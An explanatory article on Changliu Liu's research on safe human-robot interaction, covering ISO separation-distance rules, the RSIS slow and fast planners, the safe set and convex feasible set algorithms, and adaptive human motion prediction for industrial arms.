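# Changliu Liu's work on safe human-robot interaction and human motion prediction

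## Robots outside the cage and the framework of the 2019 book

Changliu Liu, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how robots can work close to people without hurting them or abandoning the task whenever somebody comes near. Much of this work concerns industrial arms, the jointed machines that grind, weld and move parts in factories. Liu calls a robot meant to work beside people without a cage a co-robot. A co-robot has to keep its distance from people whose movements nobody can fully predict, and it does this better if it can estimate where they will be a moment from now. Her research therefore has two parts, safe control and human motion prediction.

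Liu earned bachelor's degrees in engineering and economics at Tsinghua University in 2012 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Professor Changliu Liu*. She spent 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and joined Carnegie Mellon in January 2019, where she leads the Intelligent Control Lab. Her Berkeley thesis has the same title as the book she published with three co-authors in 2019. In *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, an abstract from the end of her doctorate, Liu (2017) poses the question behind all this work: how can co-robots operate efficiently and safely in uncertain, changing surroundings?

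Liu also co-founded Instinct Robotics, which builds robots for grinding, deburring and polishing. The Pittsburgh Technology Council lists her as the company's chief scientist. In the ARM Institute's *Five Questions with Instinct Robotics* (2025), she said the company grew out of a 2019 project with Siemens and the robot maker Yaskawa, in which her group's planning and control algorithms had to guide a grinding tool over the inside of a turbine part.

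### From cages to separation distances

Factories have normally used metal fences to keep people away from industrial arms. A conventional arm repeats a programmed motion in surroundings that engineers have arranged for it, and it doesn't stop if somebody is in the way. In *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, Liu and Tomizuka (2018) pointed out that fences limit a production line's productivity and flexibility, because the person's adaptability and the robot's speed cannot be combined in the same job. Masayoshi Tomizuka is a mechanical engineer at Berkeley, and the Robot Safe Interaction System (RSIS) is their design for an industrial arm. Volkswagen and BMW began to mix people and robots in final assembly in 2013.

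When robots work without a fence, other measures have to protect workers, and the international rules for these are in ISO 10218, a standard in two parts. In the current edition, published in February 2025, Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished installation, with its gripper, workpieces and program (ISO, 2025). In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared this edition with the one from 2011. The older edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave no detail on how to carry them out. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added that detail in 2016, and the 2025 edition includes most of it. According to The Robot Report, the United States adopted both parts as a national standard in August 2025.

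The method closest to Liu's concerns is speed and separation monitoring, the slow-down-and-stop rule. Sensors track the gap between person and robot, and the robot must always have enough room left to come to rest before contact. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the sum by which ISO/TS 15066 defines that room, the protective separation distance:

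$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and brakes, $S_r$ is the distance the robot travels before it reacts, and $S_s$ is the distance it travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and the two $Z$ terms cover measurement error in the positions of the person and the robot. If engineers do not measure the person's speed, they assume 1.6 metres per second. For example, suppose an arm moves toward a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds. The person can cover 0.8 m in that time, while the robot travels 0.1 m before it reacts and 0.2 m while braking. The stopping process must therefore begin when they are still 1.1 m apart, before any allowance for reach or sensor error.

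The monitored space is large, and Himmelsbach and colleagues observed that it often extends into walkways, where passers-by slow the robot down. Driverless carts do too, because the sensors cannot tell them from people. The specification allows the distance to vary with the actual speeds of the person and the robot, and Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting experiment in which variable-size safety zones cut task time by 10%. Hartmann and colleagues found that the distance formulas, previously in a supplementary document, are binding in the 2025 edition.

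The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative, since the same arm may be harmless with one load and dangerous with another. A co-robot in Liu's sense is therefore a design aim and not a legal category of machine. Part 2 does not cover robots that serve the public or hazards caused by the movement of a platform carrying an arm.

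### Safety in the hardware and safety in the motion

By 2018 several manufacturers were selling arms for use without a fence, including Universal Robots' UR5 and Rethink Robotics' Baxter. Liu and Tomizuka argued that many of these products relied on intrinsic safety, which comes from the mechanical design, motors and low-level motion control. A light arm with limited force does little damage when it hits somebody. They thought safety during the interaction still needed work, meaning how the robot perceives a person and plans its movement in response.

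Liu explained the division to Cole (2019) in *The Cobot Experience*, an interview on the blog of the equipment vendor Robotiq. "Interactive safety" is the stage at which the robot tries to prevent a collision. If that fails, "intrinsic safety" has to keep the force of the impact low enough to rule out severe injury. She acknowledged that relying on the hardware alone limits performance. Co-robots on the market were safe, she said, but their makers had achieved this by making them less capable and slower than traditional industrial robots. The 2025 standard has not removed this trade-off. It limits force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, and Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often remain the better choice for tasks that need higher speeds.

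There is a case for relying more on motion planning for safety, because a robot that can only slow down or stop loses time whenever a person comes near. One that can plan a path around the person may keep working, possibly at a speed that would be unacceptable if contact were likely. Liu and Tomizuka acknowledge that a person determined to collide with a fixed-base arm can always do so. Their safety guarantee holds only under assumptions about how people move, and they recommend using their system in addition to intrinsic safety, never as a replacement for it.

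Much of the 2019 interview was about keeping expectations realistic. Liu told Cole that users should neither regard co-robots as "superhumans" nor fear for their personal safety. Asked about human-like intelligence, she replied: "We are worried that robots are not smart at all." She placed the co-robot somewhere between a colleague and a tool, and thought that trust would come from training and time spent working with it. She agreed that an arm with a sharp blade poses a greater risk than one with small plastic parts, and said that "the application is key", the position ISO took six years later. She expected co-robots to be a good solution for 20 or 30 years, though she gave no basis for that figure, until more versatile robots could do the jobs without people.

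### A factory as a set of agents

Designing a robot's response to people first requires a description of the situation that includes them. The RSIS paper and the book both use a multi-agent framework. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a worker, a robot arm or a driverless cart. Several robots under one central controller count as a single agent.

Every agent $i$ has a state $x_i$, an input $u_i$ and observations $y_i$. For an arm, the state can be the positions and velocities of its joints and the input the torque at each joint. For a cart, the state can be its position and heading. Liu and Tomizuka connect these quantities with three equations:

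$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, w_i), \qquad y_i = h_i(x, v_i), \qquad u_i = \mathcal{B}_i(\pi_i)$$

The first equation describes how the agent moves, given its current state, its input and a disturbance $w_i$. The second gives the agent's observation of $x$, the state of all the agents and their surroundings, with measurement noise $v_i$. In the third, $\pi_i$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $\mathcal{B}_i$ is its behavior system, the rule that turns observations into the next input. The equations form a loop. When the robot moves, the worker sees it and steps aside, the robot's sensors register the step, and the robot's next input changes. Although the engineer designs only the robot's behavior system, the outcome depends on those of all the agents.

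A behavior system has three components. Knowledge consists of a cost function, which expresses what the task requires, and an internal model of how the other agents behave. Logic is the procedure that uses this knowledge to compute an action from the observations. Learning updates the knowledge or the logic while the robot is in use.

The model of the person can be quite modest. Nobody has to reconstruct a worker's intentions or muscle commands, because the robot needs only the result, a function that gives the person's movement from the present state of the person and the robot:

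$$\dot{x}_H = F_R(x_H, x_R)$$

The function includes the robot's state $x_R$ because people react to robots. This function is hard to obtain in advance, so the robot estimates it during operation with a predictor that adapts to the person being observed.

Liu and Tomizuka chose to write the robot's cost function and logic by hand and have it learn only its model of other agents. An engineer could instead let the robot learn nearly everything by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by copying examples. They chose the hand-written design because industrial robots are safety-critical and, in their view, designers should keep control over what such machines do. This seems a sound choice for a single arm with a well-defined job, but designing by hand gets harder as the jobs get more complicated. They concede that it may then be better for a robot to learn skills from human demonstration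 than for an engineer to write a cost function from scratch.

### What to minimize and what must hold

The robot's knowledge takes the form of an optimization problem. With $R$ for the robot, and leaving aside the equations for its measurements and its mechanics, it reads:

$$\min\; J_R(x, u_R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in X_S,\;\; x_R \in \Gamma,\;\; u_R \in \Omega$$

$J_R$ is the cost, which gets smaller as the robot does its task better. The robot may trade one part of the cost against another. The rest are hard constraints, which the robot may not violate to improve performance. $\Omega$ contains the inputs the motors can deliver, and $\Gamma$ contains the positions the joints can reach. The plan must also obey the mechanics of the arm, which determine how it moves under a given input. The robot's hardware fixes these three constraints. The designer chooses only $J_R$ and the safe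 set $X_S$, which contains all the combined states of person and robot that count as safe. The set includes the person's state because whether a pose of the arm is safe depends on where the person is.

One could instead add a heavy penalty for collisions to the cost function. Safety would then depend on the weights, and a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a small enough risk to the worker. A hard constraint rules out this tradeoff, but at times no available input may satisfy it.

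Liu and Tomizuka work through an example in which an arm hands a part to a person. The person takes it with the left hand, and the arm must stay clear of the right. The arm moves in a plane and has two links, with joint angles $\theta = [\theta_1, \theta_2]$. The first joint can turn 120 degrees either way and the second 90. The input $u_R$ is the acceleration of the joints. On the human side the state contains the positions of the left and right hands, $p_l$ and $p_r$, and their velocities. The cost over a planning period of length $T$ is

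$$J_R = \int_0^T \left( \|\theta(t) - \mathcal{D}(p_l(t))\|^2 + \|u_R(t)\|^2 \right) dt$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ converts a point in space into the joint angles that would bring the tip of the arm to that point. The first term therefore draws the arm toward the left hand, and the second discourages violent acceleration. The safe set requires

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{C}(\theta(t))} \|p_r(t) - p\| \ge d_{min}$$

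where $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is the whole area that the arm occupies. The cost concerns only the tip, while the constraint applies to every point on the arm, so an elbow that swings too near the right hand violates it just as the gripper would.

In a simulation, Liu and Tomizuka set $d_{min}$ at 0.2 m. With that value, if the person brings both hands together to take the part and the right hand comes within 0.2 m of the left, the tip cannot reach its target without breaking the constraint. The arm has to wait or hold back, however much this raises the cost function. The example is deliberately simple, and Liu and Tomizuka note that the arm avoids only the right hand. A usable version would need to include the head, the trunk and the rest of the body in the constraint. The 0.2 m is not comparable with the 1.1 m computed earlier, because the larger figure includes the room the robot needs to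 stop, whereas $d_{min}$ is a limit the robot should never cross, and the RSIS accounts for the speed of approach separately.

The planning problem is hard to solve in time. The arm can pass the person's right hand on either side, but the average of those two safe paths may run straight through the hand. This makes the problem non-convex, and general-purpose solvers are slow on such problems. Uncertainty about the person also grows the further ahead the robot plans, and a plan that allows for all of it becomes very conservative. Liu and Tomizuka responded by splitting the work between a slow planner for the task and a fast one for safety.

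### The book

*Designing robot behavior in human-robot interactions* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) applies the framework well beyond a single robot arm. CRC Press published the book in September 2019. Liu wrote it with Tomizuka and with Te Tang and Hsien-Chung Lin, both at the research laboratory of the robot maker FANUC America. The book has four parts: an introduction that sets out the framework, a part on theory, a part on applications and a short conclusion on the future of the field.

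The book sorts interactions by who makes the decisions. In a peer-to-peer interaction, the person and the robot each decide for themselves. They may share space, which mostly means keeping out of each other's way, or share time, which means coordinating their actions on a common job. In a hierarchical interaction, one side lets the other make some or all of the decisions, as when a person teaches a robot a movement. Each kind has its own chapter among the applications. The RSIS appears under space-sharing, next to a system for automated driving. A car among human drivers faces much the same problem as a robot arm among workers, because both have to reach a goal while sharing space with agents whose behavior systems their designers did not write. SERoCS, the successor to the RSIS, appears under time-sharing and adds perception and task planning.

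Two of the five theory chapters cover collision avoidance and fast planning. The other three address problems that keeping a safe distance does not solve. The chapter on imitation covers copying human behavior for prediction and for action. In the framework, imitation for prediction supplies the internal model of other people, and imitation for action helps with skills that are hard to specify by hand. The chapter on dexterity covers what Liu and colleagues call analogy learning, in which a robot adapts a skill it already has to a new object or task. The method matches the shape of a familiar object to that of a new one and adapts the known movement accordingly. Its applications include grasping and re-planning motions.

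The last theory chapter covers conflicts between agents, including cooperation when the agents do not all have the same information and the use of communication to settle who does what. The framework can represent communication because a message can be part of an agent's state and sending it can be an input. In their 2018 arm system, Liu and Tomizuka optimized only physical movement and listed communicating intentions as future work.

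## How the robot safe interaction system plans and corrects an arm's motion

Liu and Tomizuka's RSIS runs a slow planner and a fast planner in parallel because predictions about people quickly become unreliable. Both planners work on the same problem, but the slow one covers a whole movement, such as carrying a part to a box. The fast planner covers only the next moment and changes the arm's command if it would bring the arm too close to the person.

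### Why one planner is not enough

Suppose a robot's only information about a person's hand is that it can move at up to 1.6 metres per second, the default speed in the ISO rules. A tenth of a second from now, the hand must be within 0.16 m of its present position. Two seconds from now, it could be anywhere within 3.2 m, which is further than a small arm can reach. If the plan has to avoid every place the hand might be by then, the arm has nowhere to go and stands still. A better prediction shrinks the region where the hand might be, but that region still grows with time.

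A planner with a very short horizon avoids this problem, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) explain in *SERoCS* that it easily gets stuck in a local optimum, a position that no small movement can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. For example, if the arm's target is directly behind the person, a small step forward brings the arm too close to the person and a small step sideways takes it no nearer the target, so the arm stops. Only a longer plan can find the way round. An earlier version of the RSIS had this weakness because its slow planner ignored people. The slow planner could therefore work in advance, but the fast planner had to do all the avoiding.

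In the 2018 design, both planners take account of the person. The slow planner uses a single rough forecast of the person's path and ignores the uncertainty in it. The fast planner allows for every movement the person could make in the next moment, except those with negligible probability. Liu and Tomizuka (2017), in *Towards intelligent industrial co-robots*, compare fast and slow planning to the responses of a driver who sees a rear-end collision ahead. The driver brakes by reflex, but after a second thought may speed up and change lanes instead.

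### From the camera to the motors

In one cycle of Liu and Tomizuka's setup for a real arm, a Kinect depth camera measures the positions of the objects around the arm, and software on a first computer forecasts where they will go. The full design uses a model of the person that adapts during operation, but for this setup Liu and Tomizuka assumed that each object would keep its current speed.

The slow planner runs on the same computer. It divides a pick-and-place job into eight phases, such as moving the gripper to a point above the workpiece. For each phase, it calculates the final pose, estimates the time needed to reach it, and draws a straight line in joint angles from the current pose to the final one. This initial path ignores obstacles. The convex feasible set algorithm (CFS) then adjusts the path until the arm stays at least the minimum distance from the obstacle's predicted position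 at every step. The slow planner also adds a small margin to this distance so that the fast planner won't change the plan if the prediction is correct.

The path then goes to a second, real-time computer, where a tracking controller turns it into commands and compensates for delays and lost data. The fast planner checks each command against the latest measurements, alters it if necessary and sends a velocity command to the arm's own motor controller. It does this many times before the next long plan arrives and replaces what remains of the old one, so the arm carries out only the first part of each plan.

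### The safe set algorithm

The fast planner uses the safe set algorithm (SSA), which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in 2014. Its job is to find the command closest to the slow planner's that keeps person and robot in the safe set. Checking the distance is not enough for this, because an arm can be far enough away now and still be moving too fast to stay far enough away. SSA therefore uses a safety index that combines distance and closing speed:

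$$\phi = D - d^2 - k\,\dot d$$

$d$ is the smallest distance between the arm and the person, and $\dot d$ is its rate of change, which is negative when they approach each other. The designer chooses $k > 0$ and sets $D$ somewhat above the square of the minimum allowed distance. The index $\phi$ rises as the arm and the person get closer and as they approach faster. While $\phi$ is below zero, the slow planner's command goes through unchanged. When $\phi$ is zero or above, the command must make it fall at a rate of at least $\eta$ ($\dot\phi \le -\eta$).

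There is a second reason to include $\dot d$. The commands in this model are joint accelerations, and an acceleration takes time to change a speed and longer to change a distance. If the index contained only the distance, its rate of change at any instant would not depend on the command at all. With $\dot d$ included, the rate of change is

$$\dot\phi = -2d\,\dot d - k\,\ddot d$$

and the command affects $\ddot d$, the acceleration of the gap, immediately. For a given pose and speed of the arm, the acceleration of its nearest point to the person is a linear function of the joint accelerations $u_R$. The requirement on $\dot\phi$ therefore becomes a linear limit on the command:

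$$L\,u_R \le S$$

$L$ contains one number per joint, and $S$ is a single number. $S$ includes the margin $\eta$, the movement of the person and the motion the arm already has. The fast planner computes it for the worst movement in the range it expects from the person. Geometrically, the limit is a flat plane through the space of possible commands, with the permitted ones on one side. The fast planner then solves

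$$\min_{u_R}\; \|u_R - u_R^o\|_Q^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\,u_R \le S,\;\; u_R \in \Omega$$

where $u_R^o$ is the slow planner's command and $\Omega$ contains the commands the motors can carry out. The weighting $Q$ makes a change more expensive if it would do more harm to the task. The safe set may have a complicated shape, but this problem is convex and a computer can solve it in well under a millisecond.

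As an illustration with numbers that are not from the experiments, let $D = 0.09$ and $k = 0.2$, with the arm 0.5 m from a person's hand. If neither is moving, $\phi = 0.09 - 0.25 = -0.16$ and the fast planner does nothing. If they are closing head-on at 1 m/s, $\phi = 0.09 - 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.04$ and the planner must act. With $\eta = 0.1$, the rule requires $1 - 0.2\,\ddot d \le -0.1$, so the gap must accelerate outward at 5.5 m/s² or more. If the hand is accelerating toward the arm, the arm must also offset that acceleration.

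Raising $k$ to 0.5 lowers the requirement at the same distance to 2.2 m/s². The fast planner also intervenes sooner, because at this closing speed the index reaches zero at 0.77 m instead of 0.54 m. A larger $k$ therefore makes corrections gentler but interrupts the task more often.

The tuning must account for how fast the arm can accelerate. If the arm in the example could accelerate at only 4 m/s² in the required direction, no available command would satisfy the rule with $k = 0.2$. Liu and Tomizuka therefore choose $D$ and $k$ so that the motors can always bring the index down from zero, assuming limits on the person's speed and acceleration. They also assume that the hand stays away from the robot's base and that the arm avoids singular poses, in which it cannot move in some directions.

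Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original 2014 guarantee assumed unlimited control inputs. *Robust Safe Control with Multi-Modal Uncertainty* (2023) maps the robot configurations that have no safe command and finds many of them under a hand-designed safety index. Liu and her co-authors have also worked on computing the index automatically. Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, expressed the question of whether a safe command always exists at the boundary as an algebraic problem about polynomials. They tested the method on ground vehicles and on arms with different numbers of joints. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, addressed the same question for robots whose mechanics the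 designer knows only approximately.

The barrier function method uses the same kind of index as SSA but limits how fast the index may rise even while it is below zero. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compared the two methods, along with two older ones, in simulations of a ball, a wheeled robot and two kinds of arm. SSA intervened less often but more sharply, and which of the two was more efficient depended on how cautiously the designer had set the parameters. A hybrid did best on the vast majority of the tests. Like SSA, it waits until the index reaches zero, but it then makes the strength of the correction depend on the index. Liu and Tomizuka acknowledge that SSA's sudden switch at zero can make the arm oscillate when the controller runs on a computer that updates at fixed intervals. A smoothed version of SSA deals with this.

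### The convex feasible set algorithm

The slow planner cannot use the same shortcut, because it has to find a whole path around the person. In *The Convex Feasible Set Algorithm for Real Time Optimization in Motion Planning*, Liu, Lin and Tomizuka (2017) replace the curved edge of each forbidden region with a tangent. The planner finds the best path on the safe side of the tangents, draws new tangents from that path, and repeats this until the path stops improving.

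Liu and Tomizuka illustrate this with a flat arm that has two links, each of length 1. The danger zone begins at a distance of 1.7 from the base in one direction. The tip's position in that direction is $\cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$, so a pose is safe if

$$\cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2) \le 1.7$$

On a chart of the two joint angles, the forbidden poses form a rounded patch around (0, 0), where the arm is fully stretched out. Suppose the current plan passes through the pose $(\pi/4, \pi/4)$, which puts the tip at 0.71. Replacing the left-hand side with its tangent at that pose gives

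$$0.707 - 0.707\left(\theta_1 - \tfrac{\pi}{4}\right) - \left(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - \tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) \le 1.7$$

The edge of the permitted region is now a straight line, which makes the optimization much easier but rules out some safe poses. At (0.4, 0.4), the tip is at 1.62, which is safe, but the tangent formula gives 1.75 and excludes the pose. The next iteration can correct this by drawing a new tangent at the first solution. If that solution is (0.45, 0.40), the new tangent gives 1.62 for the excluded pose and permits it.

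Near the danger zone, the function for the tip's position is concave, meaning that it curves downward, so its tangent lies above it. The formula can therefore overstate how far out the tip is but cannot understate it, and any pose in this region that passes the test with the tangent also passes the real one. Liu and Tomizuka call this function convex, but the wording does not affect the method. The general theory describes each constraint by a function that is zero or above when a pose is safe. Where that function is convex, a plain tangent is enough. This is the case here, where the function is 1.7 minus the tip's position. Where a constraint's function is neither convex nor concave, the method adds a correction for its curvature.

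To plan a complete path, the planner draws a tangent for every obstacle at every time step. Together the tangents form a corridor past the obstacles, including moving ones. If an obstacle has a hollow in it, the planner can split it into overlapping convex pieces. Liu, Lin and Tomizuka proved that the process converges to a local optimum if the first corridor is not empty, which is guaranteed when all the obstacles are convex and none touch. Each path after the first guess already avoids the obstacles, so in an emergency the robot can stop computing and use the latest one.

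The main advantage of CFS is speed. In a simulation of a mobile robot with three obstacles and a path of 100 points, CFS took 74 milliseconds. Among general-purpose methods, interior-point optimization took 2.9 seconds and sequential quadratic programming took 47 seconds. Measured by the objective function being minimized, the CFS path was about 1% worse than the interior-point path in this case and 14% worse with 50 points, although CFS found the better path in some other runs. The speed probably matters more than these differences for a robot that has to plan again whenever somebody moves.

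### Tests with a simulated arm and a moved box

Liu and Tomizuka tested the system on two platforms that kept people out of the arm's reach. On the first, a person stood in front of a Kinect and watched a simulated six-joint arm on a screen. The arm had to hold a neutral position while staying at least 0.2 m from the person. It had no other task, so this tested only SSA, with a simple controller in place of the slow planner.

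The system updated every 0.1 seconds. Without SSA, the arm would have been less than 0.2 m from the person's body from step 30 to step 110, or about eight seconds. With SSA, the distance stayed above 0.2 m throughout. The correction began around step 22, almost a second before the arm would otherwise have come within 0.2 m, because the index accounts for closing speed. Solving for the safe command took 0.4 milliseconds on average. Calculating the limit on the command took another 3.9 milliseconds, mostly to compute the distance between the arm and the body. The result is encouraging, but people may move differently next to a heavy machine than they do when watching a screen.

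The second platform used a real arm, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD/7L, which had to pick up a workpiece and put it in a target box while avoiding a second box. The boxes stood in for a person's two hands, as in the handover example, and people moved them from a distance. In the run that Liu and Tomizuka describe, the slow planner made detours around the obstacle in two of the eight phases. The arm sometimes followed its plan exactly, but at other times the fast planner changed the motion because the box had not moved as forecast.

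CFS took 0.341 seconds on average to compute a plan, compared with 3.726 seconds for sequential quadratic programming and 2.384 seconds for the interior-point method. To reach that speed, Liu and Tomizuka had to limit each plan to six time steps. Constructing the tangents took 98.1% of the computing time, mainly because the slopes were calculated numerically, and solving the simplified problem took only 1.9%. A faster way to find the slopes would help far more than a better solver. A third of a second is still a long time near a moving person, and between plans the arm depends on the fast planner, which took less than a millisecond per step.

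The safety guarantee holds only if the person's speed and acceleration stay within known bounds, and it does not cover deliberate collisions, which no fixed-base arm can rule out. CFS in this form also requires a convex cost function and linear equations of motion.

Liu and Tomizuka also had no proof that the two planners are stable when they work together, although each has its own mathematical justification. For example, the fast planner could repeatedly push the arm off its path and the slow planner could send it back each time. The extra distance in the slow planner's constraint is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if the forecast of the person's movement is right. They left the pair's stability and optimality for future work.

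### Limits on jerk

Running SSA on an industrial arm raises another problem. The algorithm assumed that the robot could change its acceleration instantly, whereas the controller of the FANUC arm accepts only motions with limited jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots Using Jerk-Based Safe Set Algorithm*, adapted the method to this limit. Changliu Liu's co-authors were Ruixuan Liu and Rui Chen, also at Carnegie Mellon. Since the command is now a jerk, it takes one step longer to affect the distance, and the index needs one more term:

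$$\phi = d_{min}^2 - d^2 - \lambda_1\,\dot d - \lambda_2\,\ddot d$$

The coefficient $\lambda_1$ has the same role as $k$ and sets the sensitivity to closing speed, while $\lambda_2$ sets the sensitivity to acceleration. In simulations with the same human movement, raising $\lambda_1$ from 6 to 8 (with $\lambda_2$ at 6) increased the closest distance from 0.317 to 0.382 m and nearly doubled the time the safety controller was active, from 0.54 to 1.06 seconds. Raising $\lambda_2$ let the person come closer, because in this case the person was slowing down.

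They also compared the new version with the original SSA on the same simulated encounter, with a required distance of only 0.05 m. The original's commands often exceeded the arm's jerk limit, so a real arm could not have carried them out as given, and they had to cut the commands back to the limit. The resulting motion was more aggressive and the distance fluctuated, with a minimum of 0.360 m, compared with 0.446 m for the new version. Both minimums were well above the required distance, so the comparison does not show that the original would have let the arm hit anyone.

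After a correction, the controller steadies the arm and requests a new plan from its current position, because jumping back to the old path could break the jerk limit again. The researchers tested this with the real arm, which had to deliver a power drill to a person's right hand. When the person raised that hand toward the robot, the arm backed away for about two seconds, then completed the handover once the hand was still.

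Only one person took part. The method assumed that people move at constant velocity and that only one obstacle matters at a time. The researchers sampled many states to check that the arm could always obey the rule within its jerk limits, but left a formal derivation of the conditions on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for later.

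## How the motion predictor adapts to the person it is watching

Both planners rely on a motion predictor, a model that takes a person's recent positions and outputs the next few. It is hard to get right because people do not all move alike. Ruixuan Liu's master's thesis, *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), which Changliu Liu supervised, lists habits, build, mood and skill as reasons two workers move differently in the same assembly job. One worker's movements may also change over time, for example by moving the whole arm at first and later resting the elbow on the table. Recording every worker in every situation would cost too much, so a predictor trained in advance will sooner or later fit somebody badly. Changliu Liu and her co-authors deal with this through online adaptation, which changes the predictor's parameters after each new observation.

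### From hand-picked features to learned ones

The RSIS design contains a simple model of this kind. Liu and Tomizuka wrote the person's movement as a weighted sum:

$$\dot{x}_H = \sum_j a_j\, z_j(x)$$

Each feature $z_j$ is a quantity the designer picks, such as the distance to the robot, and the coefficient $a_j$ sets how strongly the person responds to it. A person who backs away from the arm would have different coefficients from one who ignores it. The robot estimates the coefficients during operation by recursive least squares, which updates a linear model from each new error without refitting all past data. The model has few coefficients to learn, but it can only combine features the designer picked. Liu and Tomizuka used simpler assumptions in their tests.

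In the same year, Yujiao Cheng, Weiye Zhao, Liu and Tomizuka replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones. In *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* (2018), they trained a network in advance and then adapted only its last layer online.

The network predicts the movement of one joint, the right wrist, because the hand is usually the part of a person closest to the robot. A Kinect camera measures the wrist's position about 20 times a second. The network takes in the three latest positions and an action label, a number that identifies the current task and comes from a separate recognition module. Each of the 40 units in the hidden layer computes one feature by taking a weighted sum of these inputs and replacing a negative result with zero. The last layer combines the features into nine numbers, the coordinates of the wrist's next three positions, which cover about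 the next 0.15 seconds. Each of the nine outputs needs 40 weights and a constant, so the last layer has 369 parameters.

During operation, the hidden layer stays fixed and the 369 parameters change. The hidden layer's features are meant to describe human motion in general, while the way they combine depends on the person and the moment. Fixing the features also makes the output a linear function of the remaining parameters, as in the RSIS model, so recursive least squares still applies.

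Many researchers at the time preferred recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Cheng and colleagues objected that these were hard to train, gave a single forecast with no measure of its uncertainty, and did not adapt. They added that their own adaptation method would work equally well on a recurrent network.

### One update at a time

For one of the nine outputs, let $z$ be the list of 40 features plus a constant 1, and $a$ the list of 41 parameters. The prediction is $a^\top z$. Once the camera has delivered the actual value $p$, the algorithm updates a gain matrix $F$ and then the parameters:

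$$F_k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(F_{k-1} - \frac{F_{k-1}\, z\, z^\top F_{k-1}}{\lambda + z^\top F_{k-1}\, z}\right), \qquad a_k = a_{k-1} + F_k\, z\,\left(p - a_{k-1}^\top z\right)$$

The gain determines how far a new error moves the parameters. It starts high, at 1000 for each parameter, so the first observations have a large effect, and it falls as more observations come in. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, which is slightly below 1, keeps the gain from shrinking to zero.

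Suppose the model has a single feature with value 2, the parameter and the gain are both 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The model predicts 2, but the camera measures 3, so the error is 1. The gain becomes $1 - 4/(1 + 4) = 0.2$, and the parameter becomes $1 + 0.2 \times 2 \times 1 = 1.4$. For the same feature the model now gives 2.8. This removes most of the error but not all of it, because the old parameter still influences the new one. Updating the gain before the parameter matters, because with the old gain of 1 the parameter would have jumped to 3 and the new prediction to 6, twice what the camera measured.

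The forgetting factor $\lambda$ gives an observation from $n$ steps ago a weight of $\lambda^n$. Cheng and colleagues start their algorithm with a factor of 0.998 and report that 0.9998 worked best on their Kinect data. At 20 measurements a second, an observation loses half its weight after about 17 seconds with 0.998 and after nearly three minutes with 0.9998. Both times are long compared with a single reach for a part, so the adaptation seems better suited to learning how a person tends to move than to following one unusual gesture. Cheng and colleagues suggest a smaller factor for motion that changes more rapidly.

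### Accuracy with and without adaptation

The Kinect recordings came from a task in which a person and a robot assembled a desktop computer. The person either inserted memory modules or fetched and fitted a disk. Cheng and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories of each motion, trained the network on 80% of them and used the rest to test the adaptation. They also used recordings of walking, running and jumping from Carnegie Mellon's public motion-capture collection.

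| Mean squared error (cm²) | Kinect | Motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-adaptable network, before adaptation | 16.4 | 30.3 |
| Semi-adaptable network, with adaptation | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Rival network, before adaptation | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| Rival network, every weight adapted | 27.3 | 21.9 |

The rival method adapts every weight in the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It started from a different network with a much larger error on the Kinect data, so comparing only the final errors overstates the semi-adaptable network's advantage. The improvement from each starting point is a fairer measure. On the Kinect data, adaptation reduced the error by 27% for the semi-adaptable network and 8% for the rival. On the motion-capture data, it reduced the error by 82% and 20%, respectively.

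On the assembly task, the root-mean-square error fell modestly, from about 4.0 to 3.5 cm. The gain was much larger for whole-body movements, which have little in common with reaching across a workbench.

The two methods differ more clearly in speed. The semi-adaptable network took 0.031 seconds to adapt to one sample, while the other method took 0.375 seconds. A new measurement arrives every 0.05 seconds, so in this implementation only the semi-adaptable network could have kept up with the camera.

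### From an error estimate to an ellipsoid

A planner that has to keep people safe also needs to know how wrong a forecast might be. Cheng and colleagues calculate this alongside each prediction. For a single output, the expected squared error is

$$X_p = z^\top X_a\, z + \sigma^2$$

where $X_a$ is the estimated squared error of the parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random noise. The true parameters may drift as the person changes, and the algorithm cannot observe this directly. It uses the average of its own recent corrections as an estimate of the drift. If it has lately had to keep changing the parameters in one direction, the uncertainty can grow.

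For a point in space, the calculation gives a matrix that describes an ellipsoid around the predicted position, longer in the directions where the forecast is less certain. Cheng and colleagues drew the ellipsoid to contain the wrist with 95% probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it extends 2.8 standard deviations from its centre along each axis, or 2.8 cm for a standard deviation of 1 cm. Without a predictor, a hand moving at up to 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 24 cm of its starting point after 0.15 seconds.

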